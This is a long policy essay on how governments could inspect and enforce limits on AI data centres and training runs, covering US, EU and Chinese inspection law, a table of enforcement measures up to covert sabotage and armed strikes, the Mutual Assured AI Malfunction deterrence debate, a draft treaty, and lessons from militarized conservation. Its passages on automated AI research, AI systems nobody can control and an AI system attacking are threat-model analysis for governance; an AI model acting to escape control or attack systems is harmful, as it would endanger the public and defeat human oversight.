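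Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to supply the Korean War. The Act lets the president demand reports, take sworn testimony and inspect books, records and "premises or property" when necessary to carry it out. The order used the power to demand reports but not the power to inspect premises. An official may use these powers only after defining the scope of the inquiry and checking that no other agency already has the information. Wilful refusal is a crime, with a maximum penalty of a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The fine would be trivial to a large AI company, but the prison sentence might deter its executives.

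People disagreed about whether this was a proper use of the Act. Supporters could point out that Congress had expressly allowed the government to collect information for studies of whether American industry could support national defence. Commerce had used this authority to survey many industries, and it is hard to argue that advanced AI has no military importance. Critics replied that permanent quarterly reports on safety tests were a form of regulation rather than a one-time survey. They thought Congress should vote openly on such a system, instead of a president basing it on a wartime statute.

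I think the supporters had the better argument about the clusters, because a count of the country's largest ones looks very much like a study of industrial capacity. On the safety tests, I think the critics did. Test results on whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon look less like such a study, although the weapon gives the government a reasonable connection to defence. The courts never decided the matter, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalised its proposed rule.

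The reporting system therefore lasted about fifteen months before a president ended it by signing an order. A future president could probably revive it just as quickly if the relevant parts of the Defense Production Act are still in force, but most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Companies have little reason to build careful reporting systems for a duty that may disappear after the next election. Congress could solve both problems with a short law that set the thresholds, let a civilian agency revise them and imposed a penalty large enough to deter violations.

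One weakness of a reporting duty is that the company writes the report. An agency can compare the report with electricity contracts and chip sales, but will eventually want to inspect the site.

### Attaching checks to exported chips

The Department of Commerce can refuse to license chips for a foreign data centre whose operator will not accept visits. It uses this leverage to carry out end-use checks, in which officials visit a foreign buyer before or after a shipment to see whether the buyer is genuine and whether the goods are where they should be and are being used as the exporter declared.

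In October 2024 the department created a special authorisation that let approved operators of foreign data centres receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, operators had to supply detailed information about their customers and security, keep records and agree to visits by US officials. Such conditions can also require an operator to report changes of ownership, refuse particular customers or keep logs of large training jobs, and can end the supply of chips if the operator breaches them.

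The host government also has to agree to the checks. China, for instance, has long insisted that its Ministry of Commerce arrange them, and for a time the ministry let very few take place. In October 2022 the US department adopted a policy that if a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, the department would put the company on its Unverified List, which makes buying American goods harder. After another 60 days it could move the company to the Entity List, which usually means the company cannot get controlled goods. China began to allow more checks, and before the end of the year the department had removed about two dozen Chinese companies from the Unverified List.

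I find this the most promising model for sites abroad, because it needs no soldiers and the refusal itself triggers the penalty, so nobody has to prove what was happening inside. But it works only while the buyer still wants something. An operator that has all the chips it needs can stop cooperating and keep its machines, though it will lose future chips, spare parts and support. The department also had only about a dozen export control officers stationed around the world in recent years, too few to visit every large data centre often, even if every country welcomed them.

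Although a civilian agency runs the export control system, companies have unusually few ways to challenge its decisions. Congress exempted most of these decisions from the law that lets people ask a court to review an agency's actions. A company can appeal within the department or go to court on constitutional grounds, but a judge will not normally consider whether refusing a licence was reasonable. These limits may be defensible for exports, because foreign policy sometimes calls for quick and secret decisions, but they would be a bad model for domestic inspections.

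### Owning the land

The US armed forces are also becoming landlords to data centres. In March 2026 the Army chose the investment firm Carlyle to develop about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data centre company CyrusOne to develop 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, according to *Army Selects Carlyle, CyrusOne for Hyperscale Data Center Projects on Military Installations* (Jamison, 2026). Both projects involve fifty-year leases. In April, *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (Nieberg, 2026) reported that the selections were conditional and that the Army was also considering sites at Fort Hood and Fort Bragg.

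The nine bases the Army offered in November again include Fort Hood and Fort Bragg, along with several weapons depots. The leases are shorter, at 25 years with a possible extension, and proposals are due by 18 January 2027, according to Cook (2026) in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*. The Army will not consider a data centre without a power plant. The developer must also be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*.

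Conservative Free Press' *AI Fortresses Rising Inside U.S. Bases* reports that the Air Force is offering more than 3,000 acres at five bases on the same model, and that a House amendment to the defence bill could slow or stop some of the Army's projects. The site is partisan, so a drafter should confirm the details of the offer in the Air Force's own notices.

The law governing these leases, in Title 10 of the US Code, requires them to let the head of the armed service cancel at any time, unless he decides that omitting this clause would promote national defence or be in the public interest. Few banks would lend billions of dollars for a building that the Army could close at will, so developers will presumably ask him to omit it. Checking for this clause is the best first step in finding out how much control the Army has over a particular site.

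A military landlord also controls the gates, so it can see who arrives and what they bring. It can learn a good deal from the power and water connections. The lease could add a right to inspect the buildings. The Army will also have some contact with the computers because it takes its rent in computing capacity.

But a lease does not automatically give the landlord access to the servers, the customers' records or the model weights. TechRadar's *US Army will host commercial data centers on 'underutilized' base land* describes the developers as "wholly in control" of the sites, from funding them to running them. Owning the land also does not generally remove a tenant's constitutional rights. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that a landlord could not consent to a police search of a house he had rented to someone else. Military bases are a special case, and courts have often upheld searches of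 people passing through the gate, but searching a private company's server hall is very different.

In practice, the Army may gain more power to keep people out of a data centre than to inspect it. Entering a base without permission can be a federal crime, so transferring border land to the military has helped the government arrest people who cross it. At a data centre on military land, the same rule would apply to journalists, protesters and perhaps a civilian inspector whose powers came from a law that did not mention such land.

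This is the practical reason that Scher and Thiergart, among others, advise keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities. Dugway, for example, tests defences against chemical and biological weapons. The United States could refuse a Chinese inspector there for honest reasons, and China could not tell whether the refusal was meant to protect the weapons laboratory or the training run. China could then refuse inspectors at its own sites on the same grounds.

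The landlord also has conflicting interests. If a base depends on its tenant's power plant in an emergency, its commander will not want the tenant shut down for breaking a rule about AI. I would prefer these leases to give a civilian agency the right to enter without the commander's permission.

The programme's stated purpose is to give the Army computing power and make its bases more resilient, and the power requirement fits that purpose well. But Jamison links the projects to a presidential order on speeding up federal permits for data centres, and Cook cites a poll in which about three in five American adults opposed new data centres in their area. Building on a base may make it easier to get past local opposition. That would not make the military purpose a pretext, and the Army did ask developers at Fort Hood and Fort Bragg how they would consult local people. Still, renting computing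 power would be cheaper, and the Army should explain why it needs commercial tenants on its own land.

### A European and a Chinese alternative

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, a civilian body, has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The rules apply to companies that put such models on the European market, even if all the chips involved are in data centres outside the EU.

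A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks when a training run passes 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, or when it becomes clear that it will. The developer must also keep technical documents on the compute, training time and energy it used, and hand them over on request. If the documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the developer's online service or by other technical means, including access to the source code. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons in its request.

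At the end of this process, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can reply before the Commission decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The rules for these models do not let the Commission's staff enter a data centre, which leaves a gap because a company that lies in its documents may also be able to hide the relevant machines. The Commission can raid offices in competition cases, so the rules could have included a similar power. But most of the information the Commission wants is in records and in the model itself, and it can get those from another continent. A company that wants European customers has a strong reason to cooperate, much as a buyer of American chips does.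 The Act also excludes AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security use.

Chinese police have a much more direct power. Regulations that the Ministry of Public Security issued in 2018 expressly cover companies that provide internet data centres. Officers may enter their business premises and machine rooms, require explanations from managers, and read and copy relevant information. At least two officers must attend, and they must show police identification and a written notice from a police authority at county level or above. The police may also test a company's systems remotely for weaknesses, but they must first tell the company the time and scope of the test.

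The rules are carefully drafted in some ways, specifying who may visit, what inspectors must show and which rooms they may enter. The American directive to provide "facilities" leaves all of this open. China's Cybersecurity Law also allows officials to use what they learn only to protect network security. The crucial flaw is that no independent person can refuse an inspection. The police decide to inspect, sign the notice and carry out the visit. A company can in principle appeal against a penalty or sue, but few would want to do so against the security services.

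The Chinese regulations were not written for AI either, and an officer checking user logs and virus protection might not notice a prohibited training run. The usefulness of a power of entry depends on the inspector's training. For most questions about AI, I would rather have an engineer study the model from Brussels, as the European rules would allow, than have a police officer visit the data centre, as the Chinese rules would allow.

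### When an American inspector needs a warrant

The US government could create its own power of entry, but the Constitution would limit its use. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and in 1967 the Supreme Court held that this protection covers businesses as well as homes. An inspector normally needs a warrant unless the owner consents.

The leading case is *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), in which the owner of a small Idaho business turned away a federal safety inspector. Congress had allowed such inspectors to enter workplaces without a warrant, which the Supreme Court held unconstitutional. However, the Court made the warrant easy to get. An inspector could obtain one without suspecting a violation, by showing a judge that the business was chosen under a general and neutral plan, such as one that selected sites by industry and number of employees.

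Industries with a long history of close regulation are an exception to the warrant requirement, because people who enter them know that inspectors will come. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a junkyard, the Court set three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, inspections without a warrant must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must adequately substitute for a warrant by telling owners that inspections will happen and limiting their time, place and scope.

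AI data centres probably don't count as a "closely regulated" industry, which the government can inspect without a warrant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a case about hotel guest records, the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, which governments have regulated for centuries. A data centre operator could argue that the federal government has hardly regulated its AI work, and that the main promises AI companies have made are voluntary. Congress might eventually change this by licensing large clusters, since the Court accepted inspections of mines partly because they were part of a detailed and regular scheme. But I would not design a new agency that depends on the courts adding a fifth industry.

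Under *Patel*, a company outside those four industries must also generally have a chance to take its objections to a neutral decision-maker before it faces punishment for refusing to hand over records. A law that fined cloud providers on the spot for refusing would therefore be risky.

A security purpose does not remove these limits. In 1972 the Court held that the government needed a warrant to wiretap people it regarded as domestic threats to national security, but left the question open for foreign powers. Intelligence officers who wanted to inspect an American company's chips would have a much weaker legal case than if they were following a foreign agent.

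Requiring a warrant would seldom give a company the chance to hide evidence at an AI data centre. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the company. A large training run takes weeks, and nobody can remove 100,000 chips in an afternoon. Logs are easier to destroy, but the law can require companies to keep copies and can treat a missing log as a violation.

A drafter could require a warrant for every inspection that the operator refuses, and make the warrant quick to obtain. A civilian inspector would show a judge either that the site was above the compute threshold and had been randomly selected, or that its electricity use did not match its reports. The warrant would name the halls the inspector could enter and the records she could copy, and would exclude model weights unless she explained why she needed them. If the site was on a military base, the warrant would bind the base commander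 too. The operator could ask the judge to narrow the warrant, but could not move chips or delete anything in the meantime.

Emergencies need only a short clause. Police can already enter a building without a warrant if someone is in immediate danger or evidence is about to be destroyed, and an ongoing attack by an AI system might qualify. The clause should require officers to justify the entry to a judge within a day or two, because the agency could otherwise extend its emergency powers at a data centre for as long as it liked.

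## Deciding what force stands behind the rules

A warrant lets an inspector enter a data centre, but she needs a separate power to act on what she finds. Her government could publish the finding, fine the company or even, if the data centre is abroad, bomb it. The government can undo most of the mild measures if the inspector was wrong, but not the severe ones, so it should require stronger evidence for more severe measures.

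### From publicity to armed attack

The table covers seven measures under American law. The first five apply to companies in the United States and the last two to sites abroad. The final column is a recommendation, because no current law sets these standards for AI.

| Measure | Who could lawfully order it | How reversible it is | Evidence it should require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The agency, if it reveals no trade secrets | Partly: a correction may not bring customers back | A documented violation, after the company has had a chance to reply |
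| Fine | A court, or an agency that Congress has authorised | Almost fully, by refund | A violation is more likely than not |
| Loss of licence | The agency that issued the licence | Mostly, though the company loses business meanwhile | More likely than not, after time to fix the problem |
| Ordered shutdown | A judge, or the agency in an emergency if Congress allows it | Mostly for training, less so for services in use | Reasonable suspicion for a pause of a day or two, more likely than not for a longer one |
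| Seizure | Usually a judge, under a statute | Yes for chips, no for copied model weights | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Covert sabotage | The president, with notice to Congress | Often not | Near certainty, and no milder measure that would work |
| Armed attack | The president and Congress, within the UN Charter | No | Near certainty about both the site and the danger |

A simple calculation shows why the standard rises. Let *p* be the probability that a site is breaking the rules, *B* the benefit of acting if it is, and *H* the harm of acting if it isn't. Acting makes sense when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, that is, when *p* is greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*). Suppose a day's pause has a benefit of 9 and a mistaken pause does harm of 1. The government then needs to be more than 10% sure. If destroying the site would add a benefit of 10 beyond what a pause achieves, and a mistake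 would do harm of 90, the government would need to be more than 90% sure.

This rule's weak point is *B*. Someone who believes that a training run could kill everybody can make *B* so large that a one-in-a-thousand suspicion justifies an attack. Comparing each measure with the next milder one helps, because a bomb adds little if switching off the machines would also end the danger. In the earlier screening example, about ten in eleven alarms were false, so an alarm alone should lead only to questions or an inspection.

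An American agency may have to go to court to collect a fine. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties for fraud, the accused have a right to a jury trial. A drafter should assume that a large AI company would claim the same right.

Revoking a licence is a stronger threat, but American companies do not need a federal licence to train an AI model, so an agency could currently revoke little except export licences. If Congress created a training licence, existing law would generally require the agency to give written notice and a chance to comply before revoking it, unless the violation was wilful or public safety required immediate action.

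Under federal law, a mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order the miners out immediately, while an inspector of ordinary workplaces has to ask a federal judge for an order. The mining rule would suit a short pause in AI training, because developers save copies of a model as they train it and can resume from the last one. Switching off a model that hospitals or banks use could do much more harm, so an order should name the work that has to stop as well as the building.

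Seizure needs a clear basis in statute. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to avert a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. The government must also pay for property it takes for public use. Returning chips largely restores the owner's position, but returning model weights does not, because officials may have kept a copy.

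A civilian agency could handle all five of these domestic measures. If an operator locked the doors, federal marshals could enforce a judge's order without having to decide anything about AI.

Covert sabotage should not be used inside the United States, where a judge can order the operator to switch the machines off. Abroad, the president has to approve covert action in writing and report it to the intelligence committees in Congress. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, although presidents have often ordered limited strikes without seeking its approval. A monitoring agency should have no part in sabotage or strikes, because otherwise companies and foreign governments would have reason to suspect every inspector of scouting for an attack.

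### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists expect states to use the most severe measures whether or not the law provides for them. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, argued that states will threaten sabotage to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. They named this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. They are concerned about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks.

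Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reconstructs the argument with the United States as the leader and China as the rival:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If China expects this, it will sabotage American AI development to prevent it.
3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

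Conclusion: the United States will not develop superintelligence alone.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also advise both countries to advance slowly while each remains able to disrupt the other, which they think is the safest likely path. Someone can accept their prediction and still reject this advice.

The first premise depends on AI systems taking over AI research, which could turn a small lead into a huge one. But even a superintelligence might struggle to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon, so China might not feel helpless. The second premise is plausible because governments take great risks to survive, though China might prefer to copy American models and avoid a war. The third premise depends on American voters caring more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance. American leaders might instead refuse to look weak, or move AI development to protected underground sites.

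Delaney gives the premises probabilities of 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming that the ones before it are true. Multiplying them gives about 25%, which he presents as the chance that MAIM delays American AI by at least six months. However, he defines the second premise as true only if Chinese attacks cause such a delay, so on his figures the chance of the delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that the attacks cause the delay and the United States then backs down. That leaves about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but a one-in-six chance of that outcome is a serious objection to relying on MAIM for safety.

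### Whether threats of sabotage would work

States can only threaten the right projects if they know what their rivals are doing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can know this. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms and data, which are harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 partly because the Chinese company had needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. Development is also spread across many laboratories, and a breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can report it.

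Arnold fears that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. It might also miss a real breakthrough. If each government knows that the other fears missing a breakthrough, both have a reason to strike first. Better spying would not entirely solve the problem, because an agent who can see how a rival's model works may also be able to steal it.

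In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They want states to reduce them through talks, inspections and other ways of making their activities visible to each other. They say most projections allow months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would leave time to react. They are right that rivals would spy on each other anyway. But a government that had already accepted sabotage as normal would have one less reason to wait for better evidence. Much of the technology for inspections is also still experimental.

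The critics also complain that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research and development fully autonomously. Delaney points out that a country could approach this gradually, adding a little computing power or automation at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war. David Abecassis objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond.

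Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is limited because everyone can see a national power failure, whereas few people outside an AI company know how much of its research the machines do on their own. Even when both sides understand the line, a state cannot enforce it reliably if it cannot tell whether its rival has crossed it.

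Escalation is the most worrying problem. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so the victim may see an attack as larger than the attacker intended. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps that states discuss in advance. States would then use small acts of sabotage to warn a rival before resorting to missiles.

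But they also say that MAIM does not depend on the victim knowing who was responsible. This is true if the aim is only to break a rival's machines, but a warning requires the victim to know who sent it. A company that suffers an unexplained failure may blame criminals, a faulty update or the wrong country. To communicate a red line, the saboteur has to admit responsibility or leave little doubt about it, which makes retaliation more likely.

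In March 2025, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised a different difficulty in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. As quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, they argued that halting an AI programme would have "essentially the same costs" as suffering an attack on it, because the state loses the programme either way. This is a major difference from nuclear deterrence. Suppose a state would gain *V* from winning the race and lose *L*, beyond the programme itself, if a rival attacked. If the rival has a probability *q* of attacking successfully, racing is better than stopping whenever (1 − *q*)*V* is greater than *qL*. In a nuclear stand-off, *L* is the destruction of the country, so even a small *q* is a strong deterrent. Under MAIM, *L* might be little more than wasted money, in which case the state may as well keep racing.

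Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM works by stopping a dangerous project before it is finished, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the threat would be useful even against a state that refused to stop, because that state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

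This answer is coherent, but it loses the most reassuring part of the nuclear comparison, which is that deterrence succeeds when nobody fires a weapon. A policy of prevention may require actual attacks, perhaps repeated ones, and each would risk starting a war.

MAIM also conflicts with efforts to protect AI companies from spies. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect AI development against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney lists policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence. One is to forgo the highest level of cybersecurity, which would leave American model weights easier to steal so that China could more easily disrupt American training. He also suggests building at remote sites away from critical military infrastructure, whereas the Army plans to put commercial data centres on its bases.

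Two of the RAND critics have since proposed alternatives. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Resilience is easier to defend legally, and a country can build it without knowing exactly what its rivals are doing. But it cannot stop a rival from creating an AI system that nobody can control.

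### The draft treaty of November 2025

A treaty could set clearer triggers and allow inspections before anyone used force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. One of the four, Abecassis, objects to a red line at automated research, and the draft avoids this objection by setting limits on compute.

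The proposal would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the reporting threshold in Biden's order and about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. A hidden cluster at that limit would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

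The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would take its main decisions by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections, track chips and set verification methods, subject to a veto by either country. It could pause an approved training run that showed worrying signs. The operator of a cluster would have to switch off its chips whenever the body could not verify how the cluster was being used.

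This last rule deals sensibly with uncertainty because it gives the operator a strong reason to cooperate and lets the inspectors reverse the decision when they get the information they need. A domestic law could adopt it for large clusters, with a short time limit and a right to go to a judge, so that an agency could not keep a company closed by never being satisfied.

The draft is more lenient towards data centres that matter to national security. Foreign inspectors could have less physical access to them and rely more on automated monitoring. The researchers explain that this makes the treaty easier to accept, because armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their sites. They admit that other countries might find it unfair. A state could also hide a forbidden project in a military facility, where inspectors would depend most on devices that are not yet reliable.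 The lighter rules should therefore apply only if the remaining checks can rule out a large training run.

A country that suspected a violation would ask for an explanation, which the accused country would have to provide within five days. The Council could then order a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours and a limit of 20 inspections a year in each country. If the Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

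Enforcement actions could include cyber operations, seizing chips and military strikes. They would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council would come first, except in an emergency. The member taking action would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, and could not use the action as a "pretext" for taking territory or changing a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

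Compared with unilateral deterrence, this gives the accused country more chances to explain itself and gives everyone else a way to test the attacker's motives. An attacker that kept bombing after inspectors had confirmed that the chips were destroyed would be breaking its published promise.

The treaty differs much less from MAIM in a dispute between the United States and China, which is the most dangerous case. Because the Council acts by consensus, either country could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the treaty. A single member could still take Protective Actions without the Council's approval. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but the attacker could block criticism of itself. The two countries would therefore be in roughly the same position as under MAIM, although they would have better information if they had been allowing inspections.

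The standard of evidence is also too low. A member could act on "credible evidence" that someone was developing superintelligence or was about to start. The draft does not define "credible", and it presumes that unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. A government might therefore bomb a hidden data centre on weaker evidence than an American court would require before imposing a fine. Negotiators could instead require two independent kinds of evidence and a refused inspection before any strike.

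### Attacking a data centre that civilians and soldiers share

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other unless the Security Council authorises it or they are acting in self-defence. Article 51 recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also act just before an attack begins, but far fewer accept the use of force against a danger that might develop later. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, it argued that Iraq would use the reactor to make bombs. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

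Hendrycks and Khoja argue that seeking dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, and the draft treaty says that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. Both positions stretch existing law. A training run that might one day give a rival better weapons is more like the Osirak reactor than an army about to cross the border. The draft cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but the fact that states use preventive force doesn't show that the law permits it.

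A new treaty could not override this rule, because the Charter prevails over other treaties. The treaty's members might consent in advance to certain actions on their own territory, though lawyers disagree about how far such consent can go. They could not consent for a country that had never joined. Secret sabotage raises the same legal problem, because a cyber operation that causes serious physical damage can be a use of force, and a less destructive one may still violate the other state's sovereignty.

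Once an armed conflict has begun, separate rules determine which buildings an attacker may hit, even if starting the war was illegal. A target must make an effective contribution to military action, as mentioned earlier, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Both conditions come from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the addition, but it accepts the basic definition.

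A data centre that runs an army's targeting software probably meets the first condition, even if most of its customers are civilians. It may not meet the second if the army can move the software to another site within minutes, as cloud services often allow. An attacker therefore needs to know what the military would lose, and cannot learn that from a list of the operator's government contracts.

Such a site can still be a lawful target if it has civilian customers, but the attacker must take feasible precautions to reduce harm to them. If it can achieve much the same military effect by disabling only the hall that the army uses, it should not destroy the whole building. It must also cancel an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. Preventing an AI system that might become dangerous in two years is hard to describe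 as a concrete or direct advantage.

Deaths from a foreseeable failure of hospital systems should count as civilian harm. Lawyers disagree more about lost data and interruptions to services such as banking, which the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres disrupted. The draft treaty gives civilians weaker protection than the law of war. It requires attackers to minimise harm to civilians where practical, "subject to mission requirements", but under the law of war the needs of a mission cannot excuse excessive harm.

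Governments also have duties towards civilians near their own military equipment. As far as feasible, they should keep military targets away from civilians and protect civilians from the effects of an attack. This is a good reason to put a data centre's military computing in a separate building with its own power supply. The Army could require this in its leases.

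## Learning from conservation inside a state's own borders

For well over a century, governments have drawn boundaries, banned activities and armed guards to protect wildlife and forests. In *Coercing conservation* (1993), the political ecologist Nancy Peluso argued that some states take up the concerns of foreign environmental groups to win support for state control of valuable land. Conservation then gives these states a respectable reason to use force against people they already found troublesome, such as minorities and remote communities that challenge their authority.

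Peluso expected this to hurt conservation too. Residents who think the state has no right to a forest may resist violently or damage the forest itself. Foreign environmentalists may also unintentionally weaken the local side of a dispute, because the state is better armed. Her argument applies even when everyone involved sincerely wants to protect wildlife, since a sincere conservation programme can strengthen a government's hold on a region just as well as an insincere one.

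### From a line on a map to an armed guard

*Territorialization and state power in Thailand* (Vandergeest and Peluso, 1995) described how states gain this kind of control inside their own borders, through a process called internal territorialization. A state controls people and resources by deciding what may happen inside a boundary. The process usually takes four steps.

1. Officials draw a boundary around a forest or park and claim the land inside it.
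2. They classify the land by permitted use, such as logging, farming or strict protection.
3. Customary activities that do not fit the classification, such as grazing or gathering firewood, become offences.
4. The state stations guards to enforce the rules.

Thailand set up a forest department in 1896. A 1964 law let ministers declare forest reserves, which eventually covered about two-fifths of the country, including land where millions of people lived. Sato, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, notes that the state could confiscate even a healthy forest that villagers managed well if they had no legal title to it. In 1991 the Thai army began moving villagers out of reserves in the north-east in the name of restoring the forest. The government gave up the programme the following year after large protests.

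Java reached the fourth step earlier. Indonesia's government gave forest guards firearms in 1962, and former military officers took posts in village government, according to a student summary by Smith that draws on Peluso's work.

A state can draw a boundary without controlling what happens inside it. Vandergeest and Peluso found that Thai officials' maps often did not match how people used the land, and many villagers carried on as before. But what they were doing was now illegal, so officials could choose when to enforce the law and against whom.

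### Yellowstone, 1886–1918

Congress created Yellowstone National Park in 1872, but gave its civilian superintendents little money and no effective criminal law. Poachers killed the game and tourists broke pieces off the geysers. In 1883 Congress authorised the Interior secretary to ask the Army for troops, and three years later it refused to pay for the civilian staff. Captain Moses Harris arrived with a company of cavalry in August 1886. Most people expected the assignment to be short, but the Army stayed for 32 years.

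At first the soldiers could expel a poacher and confiscate his equipment, but no court could punish him for killing an animal. In March 1894 an Army patrol caught Edgar Howell with several bison he had just shot. The publicity helped persuade Congress to pass a law within two months, with penalties of up to two years in prison and a $1,000 fine. A civilian commissioner heard the cases, so the soldiers who arrested a suspect did not also decide whether he was guilty.

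The Army guarded Yellowstone's geysers, fought fires and made poaching riskier, but it did not save the wild bison on its own. Only about two dozen remained by 1902, and the herd recovered partly because the government bought animals from private owners and bred them in the park. Soldiers also turned away Native American hunters, whose peoples had used the area long before Congress made it a park.

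Congress created the National Park Service in 1916, and that autumn the soldiers handed Yellowstone over to civilian rangers. Some of the soldiers left the Army to become rangers. But local businesses missed the soldiers' business, and in 1917 Congress withheld the money for rangers, so the cavalry returned and stayed until 1918. The civilian rangers kept the same boundary and hunting ban, so the excluded hunters gained nothing from the Army's departure.

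### Kruger

In *Green Militarization*, Lunstrum (2014) studied the response to rhino poaching in South Africa's Kruger National Park. The park covers almost two million hectares, and its eastern edge forms much of the border with Mozambique. Lunstrum used "green militarization" to mean any use of military staff, methods, technology or partnerships in conservation.

The army first moved into Kruger in the 1980s to control the border, not to protect wildlife. South Africa's apartheid government wanted to stop its opponents and Mozambican refugees from crossing, so soldiers built bases in the park and electrified parts of the fence. During the same period, the park turned its rangers into a paramilitary force to fight ivory poachers. The soldiers withdrew as apartheid ended, but the rangers remained paramilitary.

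Rhino poaching in South Africa rose sharply from about 2008. Horn sold for $65,000 a kilogram on the black market, and criminal syndicates paid poachers $1,000 to $9,000 a kilogram. Poachers killed 606 rhinos in Kruger National Park in 2013. The government sent several hundred soldiers to the park as part of a wider operation to guard the country's land borders, and put a retired major general, Johan Jooste, in charge of the campaign against poaching. One arms company lent the park a drone, and the charitable arm of another gave it a surveillance aircraft. Lunstrum reports that more than 300 suspected poachers died in about five years.

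Jooste called poaching "a declaration of war against South Africa by armed foreign criminals". Lunstrum argues that this language made a military response look obvious, because it presented a crime against wildlife as an attack on the country. She also points out that poaching gave the army, which had struggled to justify itself after apartheid, a popular mission, and gave arms companies a new market and favourable publicity.

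She accepts that the poaching is real and supports efforts to protect the rhinos, but she argues that militarization does harm that officials tend to overlook. Residents on the Mozambican side told her about a young man who was walking through the park to look for work in 2012 when someone mistook him for a poacher and shot him dead. Villagers near the park had been giving rangers useful information about poachers, but the killings began to destroy the villagers' trust.

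### Virunga

The managers of Virunga National Park, in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo, built an authority partly separate from the state. This does not fit the usual theory that armed conservation strengthens the state.

Belgian colonial rulers founded Virunga National Park in 1925. After the wars of the 1990s, the Congolese government could barely pay the park's rangers, and foreign funders gradually gained influence. The Virunga Foundation, a charity registered in Britain, now manages the park with the state conservation agency under an agreement that runs until 2040. The European Union has been a major donor. Emmanuel de Merode, a Belgian, has directed the park since 2008, and foreign instructors, including former Belgian commandos, have trained its rangers.

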